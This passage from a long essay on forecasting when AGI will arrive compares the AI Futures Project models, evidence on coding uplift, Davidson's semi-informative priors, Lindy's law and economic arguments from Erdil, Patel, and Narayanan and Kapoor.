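| 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | 9 months |

The full model shortens the doubling time as AI takes over more of the coding, and it accounts for changes in computing power and staff.

The revenue method assumes that a leading AI company's revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each forecaster then guesses how high revenue will be when coding is fully automated. Companies track revenue closely, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, and the forecasters assumed that growth would soon slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

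Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him about the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But the three methods share the same underlying model, and the same person supplied the guesses for each, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts. The group also acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views. Kokotajlo hadn't calculated the results before choosing his inputs, though Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

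### The evidence on uplift

Programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took longer to finish work with AI than without it, although they believed AI made them faster. A later METR study found that AI sped developers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. By early 2026, according to a discussion on AXRP, METR was struggling to measure the speedup at all because so few developers would give up their AI tools.

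Anthropic's internal survey of April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4x, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. The amount above 1 had grown from 0.25 to 3, so it had doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, which staff were using by then, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. If staff exaggerate the benefit by the same proportion each time, the survey overstates uplift but still gives the right doubling time. If they exaggerate more each time, the survey also makes the doubling time look too short.

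Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x was a compromise between these sources. He also considered Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate that AI made research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive, which suggested a higher figure for coding alone. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had forecast that AI would speed up research engineering at the leading companies by about 2x in early 2027, so Kokotajlo thought coding had reached a similar level months earlier. At the slower doubling rate, the wait in the table differs by two and a half years depending on whether one uses METR's lower figure or the staff survey's, so better measurements of uplift could justify large revisions in either direction.

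Google DeepMind's experience shows why the amount of code AI writes is a poor substitute for such measurements. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported, the company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The bottleneck arithmetic would give this result if writing code is only part of the work. AI may still have helped, though, because as improvements get harder to find, researchers may need to work faster just to keep progress steady.

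Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said in an interview reported by The News International on November 29 that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His statement and the October finding could both be true if AI's contribution grew during the autumn. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers because it relied on an internal index and records of code changes. But a forecaster can't learn from either one how much faster the company's engineers work with AI.

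### Allowing for undiscovered mistakes

Forecasters should correct a definite mistake as soon as they find it, whether the correction moves the date earlier or later. They can measure its effect by changing only that part of the old model and running it again, as was done with the nine-month bug. The five-year shift of December 2025 is harder to assess because it combined corrections with new judgements about computing power, staff and time horizons. A reader can therefore accept the point about diminishing returns without accepting the whole shift.

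People also tend to look harder for mistakes when they dislike the answer. A forecaster who checks the code only when a date seems too early will find mostly the errors that made it too early. To guard against this, forecasters can choose their inputs before seeing the resulting date and ask critics who expect a different answer to inspect the model.

A forecaster may not know whether the model changed their mind. When Kokotajlo moved his AGI median to 2028 in February 2025, he gave the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as the main reason. He added that he probably found it convincing because events such as a slowdown in gains from training on text had already shaped his intuitions. If so, treating the slowdown and the model as separate reasons for a later date would count some of the evidence twice.

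Correcting a mistake can also make a forecast less accurate if another mistake was offsetting it. The December revision greatly reduced the speed-ups expected before full coding automation. Less than a year later, METR estimated that AI had helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which Kokotajlo had thought very unlikely. The old formula was still wrong, but its exaggerated speed-ups may have compensated for something else the model underestimated.

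Lifland allows for mistakes nobody has found yet by moving his forecast away from the model's output. He did this with the old model in April 2025. The new model's date for the automated coder was late 2030, and he moved his own forecast to mid-2032. He made a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly, but he also thought a shortage of good training data, which the model doesn't represent, might slow progress.

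Lifland has some reason to expect future corrections to move his dates later, because a model of a complicated process is likely to leave out steps, and each missing step adds time. Brendan Halstead makes a similar allowance. He lowered his model's August estimates of the chance of an automated coder from 70% to 60% for arrival by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% for arrival by January 2035.

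But missing factors can also make a model's date too late. Bio Anchors left out longer training runs and, in its original form, any help from AI with research, and both omissions made its date later. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the undiscovered mistakes make the date too early or too late should widen the range on both sides. Lifland moved the date by which he was 90% sure of an automated coder from 2062 to 2085, but left more than a 10% chance that it would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo set his median a year later than the model's and widened his range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance that the automated coder would arrive by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

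## Base rates, past predictions and trend lines

Lifland expects corrections to push his dates later because a model of a complicated process will probably leave out some steps. Psychologists studied this kind of mistake decades before anyone modelled the arrival of AGI. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision making. After about a year, he asked them to write down privately how much longer the draft would take. Kahneman recalled in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

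He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

The team had taken the inside view, forecasting from the details of its own case, such as the book's outline and the time the first chapters had taken. Fox based his answer on the outside view, which sets those details aside and starts from how similar cases turned out. Forecasters call the similar cases the reference class.

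### Why the outside view usually gives a later date

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, coined the term "planning fallacy" for the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disruption is unlikely, but there is a good chance of at least one. If a plan has ten independent stages, each with a 90% chance of running on time, the whole plan has only a 35% chance. People who add a safety margin usually add too little, because they start from the original date and don't adjust enough.

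A scenario for AGI built from the most likely steps has the same weakness, so forecasters who instead look at how long ambitious research has taken usually get a later date.

The arithmetic reverses when several routes lead to the same result. If three independent methods each have a 30% chance of producing AGI by some date, there is a 66% chance that at least one will. A forecaster who considers only one of them will predict too late a date.

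Kahneman and Tversky proposed that experts keep the inside view but start from the average of the reference class and move toward their own estimate only as far as their accuracy justifies. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books sell 4,000 on average, and the publisher can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between predictions and sales, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

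AGI forecasters can't do this calculation, because nobody has invented AGI before and nobody has a record of predicting its arrival correctly. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no useful base rate, so an expert has to rely on the details. AGI looks like the same kind of question, so a base rate for it will always be a rough guide.

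Another of their findings applies even without a good reference class. When people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, the answer typically fell outside the range more than a quarter of the time. Forecasters who take this seriously should widen their ranges at both ends, whether or not they change their medians.

### Past predictions of AI

Earlier AGI forecasts are the obvious reference class for new ones. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Where a prediction gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint. Of the 95 dates, 34 were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell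 within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper became known for finding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to identify experts recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

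Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among researchers working on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half of the last group put it more than 75 years away. The AGI researchers may have been drawn to the field because they already thought AGI was near, which would produce this pattern even if their work taught them nothing about when it would arrive.

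This history is weak evidence that AGI is still far off, though sceptics often cite it. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. But until AGI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed must be wrong, and predictions of later dates, such as 2100, can't have failed yet. The failures therefore add little to the fact that AGI doesn't exist. Predictions made in 2010 that AI was 16 to 25 years away gave dates from 2026 to 2035, so the latest ones in the collection could still be right.

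The clustering is better evidence about forecasters than about AI. Someone who says "twenty years" no matter what year it is gives almost no information about when AI will arrive. That criticism doesn't apply to Kokotajlo or Lifland, whose expected waits have shrunk by decades since they began forecasting. But it does support Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that anyone giving a date for AI should be much less certain of it.

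### Davidson's priors

Tom Davidson, who later extended Bio Anchors to account for AI's help with research, built a forecast from other reference classes. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. This person has since learned only how much effort and computing power went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson then considered what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

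The mathematician Laplace devised a rule for such problems. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and initially assumes that every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failed years between 1956 and 2020, the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected.

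Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, *f*. In his preferred version:

chance of AGI next year = 1 ÷ (1/*f* + *n*)

If *f* is 1/300 and 70 years have passed, the chance for the next year is 1/370, or 0.27%. The chance over the next *k* years is *k* ÷ (1/*f* + *n* + *k* − 1). With the same *f*, 64 failed years to 2020 (*n*) and 16 years from then to 2036 (*k*), the chance is 16/379, or 4.2%.

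Seventy years of failure to build AGI lower the annual chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries isn't surprised that it hasn't come in decades. Low probabilities in this framework come mainly from the starting assumption, so the main task is choosing *f*.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose it:

- For ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build, he listed eleven past successes, which took a median of 75 years. Counting 75 years from 1956 gives 2031, but the list leaves out the fields that failed. Davidson allowed for this with a cautious estimate of 1/300 alongside an optimistic one of 1/50.
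- The second class consists of powerful technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. He supposed there were ten and expected fewer than one in twenty of them to arrive within a decade. This class guards against a method that makes every announced breakthrough look imminent.
- Technologies that transform work and society are very rare. Davidson assumed that there had been two in history and adjusted for the faster pace of modern progress.
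- Mathematicians solve about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year. This class had the best data, but Davidson thought it the least relevant.

The table applies his formula to each value of *f*.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | Chance per year after 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals, optimistic | 1/50 | 12% | 0.83% |
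| Technologies under development in 2020 | at most 1/100 | 8.9% | 0.59% |
| Technologies that transform society | at most 1/130 | 7.7% | 0.50% |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% | 0.42% |
| Ambitious research goals, cautious | 1/300 | 4.2% | 0.27% |
| Ambitious research goals, lower limit | 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort when a field is growing quickly, so Davidson also defined a trial in two other ways. One was a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers had put into AI. He estimated the field's growth from the number of AI papers, which had risen by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year. At 11% growth, a year contains about ten such trials, compared with about four at 4.3%.

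The other definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run, so a tenfold increase counts as 231 trials. Davidson expected computing to become about a hundred times cheaper by 2036. He also expected spending on the largest run to rise from GPT-3's $4.6 million to between $100 million and $100 billion.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central | High |
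|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, which explains the model, called the model useless because AI research had no identifiable "first trial" whose probability anyone could estimate. The chance of AGI also isn't the same every year, since AGI was hardly likely in 1957. Davidson tested a more realistic version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. This version gave much lower chances for the early years, but after a few decades its results were within a factor of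 two of the simple model's, because it doesn't assume any particular number of remaining steps.

The more serious limitation, which Davidson built in deliberately, is that his isolated forecaster never learns what AI can do. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term figures too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. By late 2026, most forecasters think the missing evidence makes them too low. Moving from an 8% to a 50% probability of AGI by 2036 requires evidence about 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. A forecaster can reasonably think the coding agents of 2026 are evidence that strong, but should be able to explain why.

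### The reference class problem

Kahneman and Tversky noticed that a publisher could compare a new book with others by the same author, with others on the same topic, or with hardback novels in general. Broader classes contain more cases, but the cases are less similar to the new book. The choice of class matters much more for AGI, because no class fits it well. In the first of the two tables, the chance of AGI by 2036 varies more than twentyfold, and the highest and lowest figures come from the same class.

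The starting date raises the same difficulty. With *f* at 1/100, counting from 1956 gives 8.9% by 2036. Counting from 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, gives 12%. Someone could also count from 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since then, and get 0.2%. Davidson answered that ancient years should count for less because technology advanced so slowly, and giving them less weight raises the figure to 4% or 5%.

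The economist Robin Hanson has reached different conclusions using different outside views. In 2012 he asked AI experts how far their field had come toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years, then extrapolated from that pace to estimate that the rest would take a century or more. If the field had covered a tenth of the distance in twenty years, for example, the rest would take another 180. But Armstrong and Sotala describe how Hanson had also used the spacing of past technological revolutions to argue that another one was due.

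People disagree about what counts as an "outside view". Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that the term is easily abused and that people should stop using it. It had once meant comparison with a reference class, but by then people also used it for loose analogies, deference to experts, trend extrapolation and a general distrust of strange conclusions. Armstrong and Sotala treat the reasoning behind Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 as partly an outside view, because it groups AI with other technologies that grow exponentially. Ege Erdil, who took part in the 2023 debate with Kokotajlo and Cotra, gives the same forecast as an example of reasoning from first principles.

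Critics are right that calling a forecast "the outside view" gives it no authority. A forecaster who uses the label should name the reference class and explain why it is better than the alternatives. But this doesn't mean that reference classes can support any conclusion. Davidson tried many combinations of inputs, and those he found plausible gave a 1% to 18% chance of AGI by 2036. That range is too wide for choosing a date, but it shows that near-certainty in either direction has to come from other evidence.

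### Whether caution still favours long timelines

A trend line can also serve as an outside view, though not in Kahneman's original sense. When his textbook team extrapolated from its own pace, he counted that as the inside view. Extrapolation becomes an outside view when a forecaster asks how often similar trends have continued.

The best-known AI trend now points to early dates. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, AI will be able to handle tasks that take a person a working month by about August 2027, and it will handle tasks that take a working year by autumn 2028. If the doubling time returns to its earlier average of 196 days, AI will reach the year-long tasks in early 2030.

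In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues that such trends have changed which side can claim to be cautious. Sceptics used to say that people shouldn't base beliefs about a transformative technology on hunches and long chains of argument. Schubert thinks this was reasonable when the leading forecast was Bio Anchors, which relied on a doubtful comparison between training an AI and how a brain works. Forecasters can now use trends in METR's measurements of what AI can do and in AI companies' revenue, which reflects what customers will pay for. Very long timelines require these trends to slow dramatically, so Schubert puts the burden of proof on people who expect that slowdown.

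He acknowledges that surveys of economists pose a problem for his case. In one, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI outperformed the best humans at research and coding by 2030. But the economists had to assume rapid progress, so their answers are about AI's economic effects and provide little evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Yarrow Bouchard replied under Schubert's post that rising revenue is equally compatible with an investment bubble, or with useful AI that never becomes general. Bouchard quoted the physicist David Deutsch, who says that anyone who predicts a trend without precisely explaining its cause is in effect saying "a wizard did it". Everyone knows that a car pulling away from a traffic light won't keep accelerating until it exceeds the speed of light, because they understand why it is accelerating and what will stop it.

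This is a good objection to extending a trend indefinitely, but an unexplained trend can still help forecasters make predictions. Even people who knew nothing about making chips could make good forecasts for decades using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Progress in AI also has known causes. Companies have bought more computing power, improved their algorithms and trained models on longer tasks, and forecasters can ask how long each of these can continue.

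Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend whose causes are unclear by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They thought Moore's law would have needed little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. The growth of AI's time horizons looks more fragile. It depends on enormous investments by a few companies, and a financial crisis or a government limit on training could slow it within a year or two. Schubert's argument succeeds against sceptics who claim caution as a reason for long timelines, but it doesn't establish a short timeline, since he accepts that politics or new technical obstacles could delay AI.

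### How long a trend can be expected to last

People who doubt exponential trends often point out that all of them eventually flatten into an S-shaped curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* agrees, but argues that forecasters are bad at predicting when this will happen. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling, and official forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would stall. In early 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data and predicted a plateau. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*.

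These examples come from someone looking for premature predictions of a plateau, so they don't show how often such predictions are right. The same post describes a plateau that did come. Aircraft speed records rose through several generations of engine, then stopped at around 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster.

The post's author, Scott Alexander, says the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For someone who doesn't, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. The mathematics is short. Suppose we come across a trend at a random point in its life, so that the fraction already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it has lasted *t* years, then:

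chance that it lasts at least *s* more years = *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

Setting *s* equal to *t* gives 50%. Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two.

The result depends on which trend is used, which is again the reference class problem. The scaling trend since 2019 has a 79% chance of continuing for another 22 months, the time METR's current trend needs to reach year-long tasks. But time horizons have been doubling at roughly their present, faster rate for only about two years, and that rate has only about a 52% chance of lasting another 22 months.

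The rule also assumes that the observer arrives at a random time and knows nothing about how long such things last. It doesn't work for an 80-year-old person, because we know roughly how long people live. With trends, the timing may not be random, because people tend to notice a trend once it has become impressive, which may be late in its course.

Lindy's law also doesn't account for new methods. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, as an example of a goal that needs an insight and not just steady work. They thought its age suggested that a solution wasn't close. By Lindy's law, the chance of a proof within ten years was about 6% when they wrote. But that figure depends only on the problem's age, and a new method can make earlier failures irrelevant.

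Alexander also uses the rule against sceptics who say that AGI needs a new paradigm, meaning a basic advance beyond today's language models. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he notes that nine years have passed since the transformer, the design behind those models, and sixteen since modern deep learning. The rule gives a 25% chance of another advance as important as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as important as deep learning within about five. He expects companies to exploit such an advance quickly because they already have the computing power.

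That is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that AGI is many decades away simply because it needs a new paradigm. But an advance as important as the transformer might not be the one AGI requires, and AGI may require several. If it needs two in succession, each with a 25% chance of arriving within three years of the last, the chance of having both within three years is well under 25%. Even on Alexander's figures, the paradigm that sceptics say is missing will most likely take longer than five years to arrive.

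### Extrapolation and first principles

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguishes two ways of forecasting AI. One is to extrapolate from what it can do now. The other is to reason from first principles about how hard a task is, using facts such as the brain's computing power and the amount of training data available. He thinks extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI already does passably, and first principles for tasks it can't do at all.

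Erdil's main evidence is how badly people have guessed which abilities would come next. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would be useful for tasks whose rules a programmer could write down. Deep learning then produced programs whose rules nobody had written. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, omitted programming, mathematics and answering questions, which were among AI's most prominent uses by 2025. Erdil also attributes Hanson's forecast of a century or more to extrapolation, so in his account the method has misled people toward late dates as well as early ones.

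For his own estimate, Erdil argues that companies already have enough computing power to run and train something comparable to the brain, and enough data for most tasks, but lack a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution needed at most about 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find one. Humanity has so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP on AI, and Erdil expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, fifteen tenfold increases remain before 10⁴⁵, and three of them would come by 2030. If each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, the chance of success by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%, which he halves to allow for errors in the model.

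The inputs are very uncertain. Starting from 10²⁶ lowers the probability from 20% to 16%, while replacing the upper limit with Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ for evolution raises it to 27%. The assumption that every step is equally likely expresses ignorance, much as Laplace's rule does. Erdil considers 10% too low because developers could use more computing power to compensate for a worse algorithm. His calculation is therefore more useful for showing that a large jump in ability is possible than for predicting when one will happen.

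His distinction between the two methods is more helpful. Models already complete long software tasks, so METR's trend is a reasonable guide to coding over the next year or two. But models are still poor at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing, and a trend in checkable software tasks contains little information about when their judgment will improve.

### Where the base rate and the trend conflict

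Lindy's law can support either side. If it is applied to the seventy years without AGI, it gives a 12.5% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2096. Davidson's formula approaches the same rule when the number of failed years is large compared with 1/*f*. But Lindy's law also implies that AI's improvement since 2019 will probably continue for several more years. Both predictions can be correct, because a technology can improve for a long time without reaching a particular goal.

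The history of failed predictions justifies wide ranges and some distrust of detailed scenarios, but it no longer justifies dismissing early dates. Given the trends, it is reasonable to expect AI to handle much longer software tasks soon, but a forecaster needs a further argument to extend that expectation to AGI.

How much forecasters disagree depends mostly on that further argument. Suppose two forecasters both accept the 79% chance that scaling continues until AI can do year-long software tasks. One thinks AGI would then have a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, which gives about 40% overall. The other thinks the chance would be 10%, which gives about 8%, the same as Davidson's estimate from 2021. Since they already agree about the trend, more data on time horizons would do little to narrow their disagreement. They would learn more from seeing whether AI that can finish a year's programming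 can also do the rest of a researcher's job.

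## From impressive systems to automated work

Many forecasters became more sceptical about near-term AGI when they considered not just test scores but how much work AI replaces and how much money it earns. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) observed that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict.

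Patel wrote that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he decided that he had underestimated what jobs involve. For example, a biologist he met at a dinner looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher at the table replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained to do it. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and most jobs require a hundred such judgements a day. Patel argued that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each judgement.

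Patel admits that he is moving the goalposts and thinks this is justified. Dropping a test is reasonable if AI can pass it without being able to do the work. But nobody can refute a sceptic who finds a new missing ability after each success, so this kind of argument needs to include predictions. He did predict that by 2030 AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year and models would be much better at learning on the job, but AI would not have automated all knowledge work.

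### Erdil's case for a long wait

Erdil (2025) had made the economic argument in more detail that April in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten years.

Erdil began with the common argument that AI has come so far in five years that it can't have far left to go. This extrapolates a trend, but people rarely say which one. No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, and nobody knows how "impressive" a system must be before it can. Someone could instead extrapolate labour's share of the American economy, which should fall as machines replace workers. That trend implies a wait of a century or more. Erdil used this figure to show how much a forecast depends on the choice of trend, not as his own estimate. It would make a poor forecast because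 labour's share might hardly move until AI could do whole jobs.

He preferred revenue, particularly that of the chipmaker Nvidia, which sells to most of the industry and publishes its accounts every quarter. To find an endpoint, he estimated what the world pays for remote work. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its longer-run exponential rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

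Erdil expected growth to slow long before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, rising from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. Nvidia's annualized revenue had also been growing linearly since early 2023, by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, getting there would take centuries, which he thought too pessimistic. He preferred a forecast in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled.

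In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice the figure of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Its annualized revenue of $463 billion had risen by about $59 billion a quarter, nearly three times the pace of the straight-line growth Erdil described. Applying his three assumptions to the new figures gives very different dates.

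| Nvidia's growth after autumn 2026 | Revenue reaches $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|
| Revenue keeps doubling every year | early 2032 |
| Growth rate falls 30% with each doubling | about 2046 |
| Revenue rises by the same dollar amount each year | about 2110 |

Erdil said he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue doubled every year for eight years. The latest year's growth is evidence against his view, but most of the eight years are still to come. The table also shows that his long forecast depends far more on the slowdown than on the $20 trillion figure.

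A commenter on Sharmake's repost of the essay objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not what they get out of it, and pointed out that Erdil hadn't asked whether recent AI had automated any work. One study of customer support had found that language models helped new employees but made experienced ones less productive. Another participant attributed Nvidia's growth to chip factories switching from other customers to AI companies. That can't continue once AI takes most of the supply, which this person expected between 2027 and 2033. If AGI hadn't arrived by then, its chance of arriving soon afterwards would drop.

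### Moravec's paradox and the supply of chips

Erdil's second argument was that AI would need enormous computing power to do all remote work. It starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Human brains didn't evolve to do arithmetic, so computers do it billions of times faster than people. Computers are about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at research tasks that require many steps. Erdil expected this advantage to shrink further as AI took on work that suits human brains better.

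He therefore compared the computing power of the world's chips with that of human brains. He estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which makes nearly 10²⁵ for humanity. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²¹, roughly 2,000 times fewer. He calculated that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on computing could provide ten times the computing power of all human brains, so he took this as a natural time for AI's work to overtake people's.

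The date depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded that July, host Rob Wiblin says the world's supply of computing power for AI is tripling every year. At that rate a 2,000-fold increase takes about seven years, so chips would match brains around the end of 2031. AI would also only need to match the people who do remote work. If they are a tenth of humanity, the date would be another two years earlier. But the tripling may not last, because the number of machines that print advanced chips is rising by only 20% a year, and Wiblin expects AI to use a huge share of all new chips by 2030.

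Evidence from 2026 also goes against Erdil's view of costs. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks, in which using AI cost around 3% as much as using a person, even as the tasks grew longer. Most of these are software tasks, so they don't test Erdil's prediction for other kinds of work. Erdil had also calculated that the industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, roughly the world's average output per person. Revenue per chip hadn't risen since ChatGPT appeared, and he thought it might fall. Yet the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, so customers presumably had more valuable uses for it.

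Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, also expects AI to transform the economy slowly, but he rejects Moravec's paradox. In a January 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, he calls it "neither true nor useful".

### Whether software could run away on its own

Forecasts of AGI within a few years usually assume that AI will automate AI research before it automates most other jobs, and will then speed up its own development. Erdil thought a "software-only singularity", in which this feedback keeps speeding up progress without more chips, was unlikely. He thought a researcher's job was about as messy as other remote jobs, so he saw no reason for AI to master it much earlier. He also expected researchers to run short of data and of computing power for experiments. And many improvements in algorithms work only in very large training runs, so software might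 not keep improving at its usual pace if the supply of chips stopped growing.

He called these arguments "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, in the following decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubled.

In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is far short of tenfold. But Erdil had also said he didn't expect substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right that AI caused most of the speedup, substantial acceleration has come much earlier than that. This is the most important evidence against his forecast, because his argument for later dates than those in AI 2027 relied on broad automation coming first. People who attribute the faster progress mainly to spending can still hold his view.

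### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a different reason to expect slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people will remain in control of AI and that its effects, though important, will spread over decades, as those of earlier technologies did.

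"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes three stages: invention, which produces new methods such as large language models; innovation, which turns methods into products; and adoption. Each stage has its own speed limits. In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals then adopt the editor to create simple apps, and much later society may adapt to software that everyone can tailor to their own needs.

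Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also uses software engineering as his main test case. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. AI has reduced the time spent writing code, which he says was only about a third of the work. The other two parts may be growing. He adds that AI came close to human quality in translation nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed about the same.

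These examples count against using employment to measure how close AGI is. When a task becomes cheaper, customers may buy more of it, so the number of jobs can hold steady while machines do most of the original work. Labour's share of income has the same weakness. A forecaster relying on either measure could conclude that AGI is a century away until shortly before it arrives, or even after it has arrived.

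The argument is mainly about how quickly AI will change the economy, so it doesn't by itself justify a later date for AGI defined by ability. In 2029 a company could build AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, and hospitals could still be deciding whether to use it in 2040. Similarly, Narayanan agrees with people who say AGI is already here if they mean that today's models could transform the economy once society has dealt with the obstacles to using them. He thinks that could take a couple of decades.

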